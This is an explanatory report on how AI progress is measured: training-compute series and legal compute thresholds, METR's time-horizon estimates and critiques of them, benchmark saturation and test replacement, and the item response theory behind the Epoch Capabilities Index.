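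The dashboard still shows fivefold growth because it follows the models with the most training compute, and these were no longer the same as the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used far more compute than GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models. A reader who took the fivefold trend as a record of the leading models would have been wrong about most of them. Epoch AI expected the gap between the two groups to close, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the compute budget. It also forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

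The shift also raises the question of which compute to count. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, in a separate column from the main figure. That choice hardly mattered when later stages made up 1% of the total. Whether to count experiments matters too, since they took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. And when a large model generates training material for a smaller one, trackers have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate it in the smaller model's total.

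Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model after release, which is substantial for agents that work for hours. Chip series include this compute, but peak operations per second measure it poorly because a model's speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while the count of 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

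### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Epoch AI estimates that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. If that comes entirely from needing fewer operations, then fivefold annual growth in training compute has the same effect as fifteenfold growth would with unchanged methods. After three years, training compute would have grown 125-fold and effective compute about 3,400-fold.

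An input series therefore understates progress, and the gap widens every year. A tracker could publish the effective amount instead, but estimating it requires comparing the test scores of old and new models, so the corrected series would have the same weaknesses as the tests. The correction can also vary with the choice of test. Epoch AI describes its estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining from the reasoning-model techniques as a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

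### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers chose training compute for much the same reasons as Epoch AI. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million.

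A developer can calculate total training compute before training starts, but can't test a model until it exists. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford runs that large. The hypothetical model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP falls below both the European and Californian thresholds. Llama 3.1 exceeds only the European threshold, and Grok 4 exceeds both.

The thresholds do not rise as training runs grow. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs take only 17 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26. Better algorithms also make models just below the thresholds more capable every year. Both laws allow for this to some extent. The European Commission can change the threshold or classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions.

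These laws only partly help the people who keep the series. Companies near a threshold now have a legal reason to count their operations carefully, and their counts will be far better than an outsider's. An estimate of 10^25 that Epoch AI labels "likely" could mean anything from 10^24 to 10^26, which is too wide a range to show whether a law applies. But companies give their counts to regulators, not to the public. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as systemic risks, which may reveal that a model passed 10^25 but not by how much.

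The laws may also define training compute differently from the tracker. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total. The preamble to the European act also includes the generation of synthetic training data, and Epoch AI regards whether to count this as an open question. The same model could therefore have three different totals, each correct under its own definition.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to keep training compute below it, which they didn't have when training compute was only a statistic. They could train a smaller model and use more computation on each question after release, since neither law counts computation during use. GPT-5 suggests that this may be sensible engineering anyway, so it would be hard to tell from a tracker's data whether a company was avoiding the threshold or had changed its methods for other reasons.

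### Comparing the kinds of series

The table compares input series with benchmark scores and time horizons.

| Series | Durability | Closeness to risk | Ease of understanding | Dependence on company disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No ceiling, but the meaning of "training" is shifting | Distant: says nothing about what a model can do | Hard: few people have a feel for 10^26 operations | High for individual models |
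| Chips and power | No ceiling, and the unit is stable | Most distant: includes every use of AI | Fairly easy when compared with a city's electricity | Lower: chipmakers' financial reports cover most sales |
| Benchmark scores | Often only a few years before saturation | Closer, especially if the test covers a dangerous skill | A percentage looks simple, but readers must know the test | Low for published scores; testers need access to the model |
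| Time horizons | Longer than most benchmarks, if someone keeps adding longer tasks | Closer: concerns work that an agent can do alone | Easy to state and easy to misread | METR needs access to the models |

No measure in the table does well on every criterion. Chips and power will probably still be measurable in 20 years, but a doubling of the world's chips could mean more dangerous models or just more customers for the existing ones. A test of hacking skill tracks a specific danger much more directly, but it may be useless within two years.

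Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon rose from five minutes to over two hours, while most of the best models stayed within three times GPT-4's training compute. Someone who followed only training compute could have concluded that little was happening. Comparing the two series could have shown them that developers were getting much more out of about the same amount of training, and that a law or forecast based on training compute alone was becoming less reliable.

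## Estimating the length of task an AI agent can finish

Some people now treat METR's time horizon as AI's equivalent of the Keeling curve for the climate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) mentions one such comparison, by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, but treats the horizon as a statistical estimate that others can criticize and improve. The estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, how fast people did them, and what curve METR fitted to the results.

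### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three sets. Sixty-six, written for the study, are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. These short tasks make it possible to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the worker has to work out the rules for converting data to a new format from examples, then write a program that does the conversion. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering.

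METR hired skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, the square root of one times four.

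METR's researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. Estimates became more common as the task set grew. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the 2026 set have an expert's estimate instead of a valid human timing. Human timings are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for new models. METR (2026) had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the results. Where a task had a range of possible scores, METR set a pass mark at the level of human performance, so that every run counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fitted this curve:

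p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to finish the task, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR picks the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. An agent's results on similar tasks tend to match, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of them.

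Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, about average on METR's tasks. A 30-minute task is the horizon halved twice, so the bracket is 2, the exponent is −1.2, and the agent's chance of success is 77%. On a four-hour task, its chance is 35%.

The same formula gives the 80% horizon. The odds of success at 80% are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so two hours must be halved 2.31 times, which gives a task of about 24 minutes. GPT-5 is a similar real case, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's figures relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

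### The seven-month doubling

METR published its first results in March 2025, and a revised paper added OpenAI's o3, released that April. The revision covers 12 frontier models and four slightly behind the frontier. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. They found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Because o3 was well above the line, Kwa and colleagues suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024. METR has since found shorter doubling times using later task sets.

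METR trusts the slope of the trend line more than any single model's estimated horizon. If the test tasks are unusually easy for their length, the estimates for every model will be too long, which raises the whole line without making it much steeper.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between workers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves these attempts out because many failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, but people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so this excludes almost half of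 them.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger workers did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and change the slope of the trend. METR has not released the data needed to check. Apart from this possible error, a claim like "horizons have doubled about every seven months" is better supported than one like "this model can do two-hour tasks", although the second is easier to remember.

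### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures difficulty, not running time, so an agent may need far less than two hours for a two-hour task. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less information. An agent cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

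The 50% is also easy to misunderstand, because it is an average over tasks and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the agents. If length alone determined an agent's chance of success on a task, all its runs on that task would have the same result about 60% of the time. They had the same result 83% of the time. Letting an agent retry therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. Three such attempts would include at least one success 88% of the time, but more attempts do not help with a task that the agent always fails.

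The horizon also does not cover all jobs. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with a clear test of success. The people who set the times were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours could take the regular maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

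### Is a doubling always the same amount of progress?

METR's formula assumes a particular shape for the decline in success as tasks get longer, but other shapes are plausible. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, and the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. If the agent's horizon is two hours, its chance of success halves with every two hours added to the task. Toby Ord proposed this kind of rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

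Under this rule, the agent's 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, compared with 24 under METR's formula. Its 99% horizon would be about 100 seconds, compared with 36. The two curves agree exactly at 50% but differ almost threefold at 99%, the reliability someone would want before leaving an agent unsupervised. GPT-5's figure of 25 minutes can't show which curve is right, because METR read it off its own fitted curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

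The choice of curve seems to matter little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both kinds of curve to mathematical programming problems and got closely matching rankings and similar horizons. It describes METR's curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve built from smoothly joined pieces. The curve could vary in steepness but never fall. To test it, they repeatedly fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted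 the results for the rest. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models of GPT-4's era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moves some of their estimates outside METR's original confidence intervals.

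An earlier analysis, *BRIDGE* (2026), found that a straight line fits METR's tasks well, accounting for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Both results can be true, because a line can fit well over a range from seconds to 30 hours and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore still represent roughly equal gains in ability, but the labels in minutes are unreliable around GPT-4's level. The 27-fold gain that Obsolete reported between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is still a fair indication of a large improvement, though the claim that GPT-4 could handle five-minute tasks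 is weaker.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. They warn that others could appear as METR adds longer tasks, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal them. They don't dispute the exponential growth, because release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Growth that looks exponential can be the early part of an S-curve, which starts to slow at a turning point halfway to its ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It estimates that the turning point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

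Ge and colleagues also offered a more detailed model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base language model and one for the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They put the first curve's inflection point in November 2024 and expected the second's in June 2026. When one technology levels off as another takes off, the product of the two curves can look exponential for years, but it then flattens without another breakthrough. They presented this model as a plausible alternative and said continued exponential growth was also plausible.

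Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve fits the horizons far more closely than METR's exponential does, but largely because of how they measured the errors. They minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR used logarithms. If a curve puts GPT-2 at one minute when its horizon was two seconds, the error is under a minute and hardly counts beside a 20-minute error for GPT-5, even though it is nearly five doublings on a logarithmic scale. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

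In response to such proposals, METR says it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about the ceiling, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Its 2025 paper compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, and found that the exponential fitted much better than either.

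The best models around June 2025 had horizons of between one and a half and two hours. If that was halfway to the ceiling, the ceiling is between three and four hours, which can be checked directly against newer models. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval started below two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which led Cotra to call earlier forecasts too conservative.

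According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported the 12-hour figure as about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR had also changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by 55% as well brings it to five to six hours, at the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours.

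The simple S-curve, which had progress stopping at six hours, was wrong. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had to warn about measurements above 16 hours. By November the best models had reached about a working week, according to figures that Faisal reports.

There has been less time to test the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. The main evidence since then is the November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. Newsroom America reports that growth was still exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, though models did worse on tasks that required judgment. The update shows no plateau, but METR had again added new tasks, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier horizons. The model is also hard to refute,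 because a failed forecast could be attributed to a new breakthrough.

METR's original trend line has also turned out too low. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours, about half a working week, by the end of 2026. The original paper's central estimate for reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was mid-2029. A 40-hour horizon would need only about two more doublings to reach one month, and at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen around the middle of 2027.

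### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that others had published. Many benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the reported score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave results within 25% of the full method's. The figures for how long humans take were often rough. For one high-school mathematics contest, Thomas Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, estimated how long each question should take.

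Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, so METR's own tasks were typical of this group. Agents that operated websites and desktop programs had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, about a minute or two. They were improving at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

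The method doesn't work in domains where longer tasks are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mainly because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments of it. METR leaves out a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. At a slope of 0.6, each doubling raises the odds by 82%.

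Price was no better a guide to difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between how long a task takes humans and AI's success at it, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also suspects that its sample overrepresents areas of fast progress, since people may tend to build benchmarks where models are about to improve. The benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

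## Keeping a series going when its test becomes too easy

A test can measure progress only while models still fail part of it. It is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The people who maintain the series must then end it or switch to a harder test, on which the same score represents a different level of ability.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

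*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this cycle in MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing scores 25%. When MMLU came out in 2020, the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and chance could explain the differences among them. AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

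Even before a test saturates completely, its ceiling makes improvements look small. GPT-4 scored 6.6 points below 93%, and GPT-4.1 scored 2.8 points below it. The newer model closed more than half of the remaining gap, but its score rose by less than four points on a chart that runs from 0 to 100.

In January 2025, MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, and others introduced a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score in Phan and colleagues' paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 8%. Lee starts the series with OpenAI's o3-mini at 13.4% and shows Google's Gemini 3.1 leading in April 2026 at 44.7%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

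The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Subtracting 68 from 74.2 would be a mistake because both the model and the questions are different. Joining the two series would require running the same models on both sets under the same conditions.

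If someone plotted all these scores as one line, it would climb to 90%, fall to 8%, climb to 74% and dip again at HLE-Diamond. A casual reader might conclude that AI keeps failing, when test writers are actually making the tests harder. A simple experiment could check this conjecture by showing some people the broken line and others a spliced one, then asking both groups how much AI had improved. Scores levelling off near the top of an old test did mislead the *New Scientist* reporter who wrote about GPT-5.

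Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. In Lewis's view, AI has no such scale, because every test measures something related to capability but not identical to it. On this view, splicing tests together can make a series continuous, but it can't make ten points at the start represent the same improvement as ten points at the end.

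### How METR enlarged its task set

METR's time horizon ought to last longer than a quiz, because its tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours of human work. Lee calls this a clever way to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-5. But by the end of 2025, the best models were getting close to the longest task in METR's set.

Version 1.1, released in January 2026, enlarged the task set by 34% and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Because METR also revised or dropped many old tasks, only 102 of the 228 tasks carried over unchanged. Most of the revised or dropped tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let an agent pass without doing the work.

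METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had never been near the frontier, so new figures for them would hardly have affected the trend. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so METR kept their old values and combined them with the new estimates in a hybrid trend. The table gives METR's doubling times.

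| Models included | Old task set | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure didn't change, but the recent trend became steeper. The hybrid series also fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one. Its unchanged doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three earliest points are the old values. Still, new values for those points couldn't change the doubling time much. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5, at five hours and 20 minutes. If the new tasks had halved the earliest models' horizons, that would add one doubling and shorten the average doubling time by only about 7%.

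The choice of tasks matters much more over a shorter span. The new tasks lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, so the measured gain between them rose from 26-fold to 61-fold. Obsolete had compared a similar 27-fold gain with a 33-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and taken the difference as a sign of relative slowdown. With the new estimate for GPT-4 and the old one for GPT-3, the earlier gain shrinks to about 23-fold, well below the 61-fold gain that followed, and progress appears to have sped up.

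METR notes that the new doubling times fall within the old confidence intervals, but says this is less reassuring than it sounds because those intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap heavily. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the better task set worth a slight change in what the series measures.

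The start date affects the headline doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. Counting only models since 2024 cuts the doubling time on the old tasks from 196 days to 109, and switching to the new tasks cuts it by a further 20 days. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated METR's update as confirmation that horizons were now growing tenfold a year, though it allowed that METR's choice of tasks could be responsible. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the rate already measured on the old tasks for models since 2024.

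METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates on Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons on both systems. METR concluded that most of the revisions came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

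### What happens near the ceiling

Saturation pushes quiz scores together but makes METR's estimates spread out. To estimate an agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. When the agent fails few tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but hardly limit how long it could be.

Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. If it simply drew 228 tasks at random from the set, with repeats allowed, about one sample in eight would contain two or fewer of the very long tasks, and about one in eight would contain eight or more. Estimates for a model that can do most day-long tasks would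 therefore vary widely from sample to sample.

The long tasks added in version 1.1 helped at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was more than five times the estimate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

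Cotra reports that the test set behind that estimate contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20 hours. Lee thinks the Opus 4.6 result did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating, and argues that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

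Metavert gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Relative to the estimate, this interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean METR knew more about the stronger model. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times, which were estimated for most of the long tasks. According to ErnestScribbler, allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a better entry for the record than any exact number.

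### Why Claude Opus 4.6 has two horizons

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours on February 20, 2026, then lowered the estimate to 12 hours on March 3 after correcting a regularization mistake. METR's log includes both dates but doesn't list the models affected or their old and new values.

People kept citing both figures. In an article published on April 2, Lee gives 12 hours but quotes Becker giving 14.5. The difference is small compared with the model's confidence interval, and smaller than the effect Becker expected from one task. But a reader who saw 14.5 in a February article and 12 in a March one could easily think that the model had become less capable or that METR had tested a different model.

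GPT-5 has had at least three horizon figures: METR's old and new estimates, and the three hours that Lee gives. Quoting a horizon without the version and date leaves out information that can change the number by half.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged task set, version 1.1, as "nearly saturated". Nguyen and Fithian note that the plot then ended with Claude Mythos in May, and METR's next large update came in November.

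The title of that update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Some of the tasks METR added depend on judgment and have no automatic test of success, according to Newsroom America.

Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the two recent doubling times in version 1.1, 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Whether it is faster or slower than before depends on which models and tasks go into the fit. Comparing it with the well-known seven-month figure would mix the effects of newer models, a later starting point and different tasks.

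The new tasks also make it harder to judge old forecasts. In March, Cotra guessed that the best horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. In April, Lee extended the older trend and expected a horizon of 40 hours sometime in 2027. Both were thinking of tasks like those in version 1.1. The figure reported in November, about a working week, suggests that Lee's projection was too low and Cotra's guess too high. If the new tasks are harder for their length, Cotra may have been closer than this comparison suggests.

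Each extension is also more expensive than the last. METR pays the people who time its tasks at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Nguyen and Fithian say each task typically gets about four attempts, which would bring the cost to $32,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest task will have to grow about a hundredfold every two years to stay equally far ahead. A 30-hour task would have to be replaced by one of 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. The horizon would double five more times while one person finished it. METR will probably have to rely on estimated times for tasks this long, and errors in those estimates will directly affect the horizon.

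There may not be many tasks of that length. METR counts a task only if people can't simply split it into independent pieces. Cotra points out that one person has to fix a single bug from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long software project and may benefit from dividing it. A project of several years usually consists of many shorter ones. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. That might suit long projects better, but it would change the unit, and METR would need to remeasure many existing tasks to connect the new series to the old.

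### Replacing tests inside an index

The AI Index comes out as a new report each year, so its editors can change tests without revising earlier editions. The 2024 edition reported that models had saturated several established tests, including ImageNet, and highlighted harder ones such as SWE-bench, which asks models to fix problems in real software. The 2025 edition reported that the best score on SWE-bench had risen by 67.3 percentage points in a year. By the 2026 edition, the best models had nearly matched the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of such problems.

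This arrangement preserves the old values, since nobody revises a printed edition, but it leaves readers to connect them. Someone who wants to follow progress from ImageNet to SWE-bench must combine an image-recognition test with a software-repair test, and a model's score on one can't be converted into a score on the other.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. When tests become too easy, it replaces some of them and issues a new version of the index. Version 4, released in January 2026, dropped three popular tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming and added harder ones. The top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had become less capable. Version 5 followed in October 2026.

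Readers can tell from the version number that the two scores aren't comparable, but news reports and screenshots often leave it out. Because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, it can score current models again for each new version and use the overlapping scores to splice the versions together. The AI Index takes many of its figures from other organizations, so it depends on what they choose to rerun.

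### A checklist for changing tests

METR's revisions suggest a procedure that any tracker could follow when it replaces a test.

- Run several models on both the old and new tests, and choose them from across the range of ability. In the seven cases where METR printed both horizons, the new tasks lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised the five later ones by between 7% and 55%. If METR had measured only GPT-5 again and applied the same increase to everything, GPT-4's horizon would have gone from 5.4 minutes to 8.4. The actual new measurement was 3.5.

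- Measure old models again while they are still available. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, even though it had to use the old software. If the testing software changes too, run some models with each system on the same tasks, so that the effects can be separated.

- Put a version and a date beside every number, including numbers in press releases and on social media. "GPT-5: 3 hours 34 minutes (version 1.1, January 2026)" takes up little more space than the time alone.

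- Keep the old values public, along with the raw results. METR still offers its original series beside version 1.1. Corrections need the same treatment, with the old value, the new value and the reason in one place. METR's log entry for March 3 gives the reason but not the values.

- Mark the break on the chart itself. METR used gray for old estimates and blue for new ones, and both colors for the three early models whose old values it carried into the hybrid trend. Where a model has gone beyond the range of the test, draw an upward arrow from the highest length that the test can measure reliably, which for version 1.1 was 16 hours.

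## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

When METR changes its tasks, it runs some of the same models on the old and new sets to connect the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) similarly links dozens of benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. Readers can then compare GPT-4 with 2026 models even if they were not tested on any of the same benchmarks.

### From school exams to AI models

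The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Suppose two classes sit different mathematics exams and average 70% and 60%. The first class may be better, or its exam may have been easier. If ten questions appear in both exams, the examiners can use the results on those ten to work out how much harder one exam was and place every pupil on the same scale.

In the ECI, AI models take the place of pupils and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

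expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table shows the expected scores of two models on two benchmarks that both have a slope of 0.1.

| | Benchmark of difficulty 120 | Benchmark of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 150 | 95% | 50% |
| Model at 130 | 73% | 12% |

In practice Epoch AI has the scores and must work backward. For a score p, the formula rearranges to:

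ln(p / (1 − p)) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

For the stronger model, the left side is 3 on the easier benchmark and 0 on the harder one. For the weaker model, it is 1 and −2. The left side drops by 3 for both models, so the benchmarks differ in difficulty by 3 / 0.1 = 30 points. If a third model took only the harder benchmark and scored 27%, and a fourth took only the easier one and scored 88%, both would have a capability of 140, even though they had no test in common. Calculating the 30-point difference required models that had taken both benchmarks.

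The example assumes that the slopes are known, but Epoch AI estimates them together with the difficulties and capabilities. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply over a narrow range of capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should improve its score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

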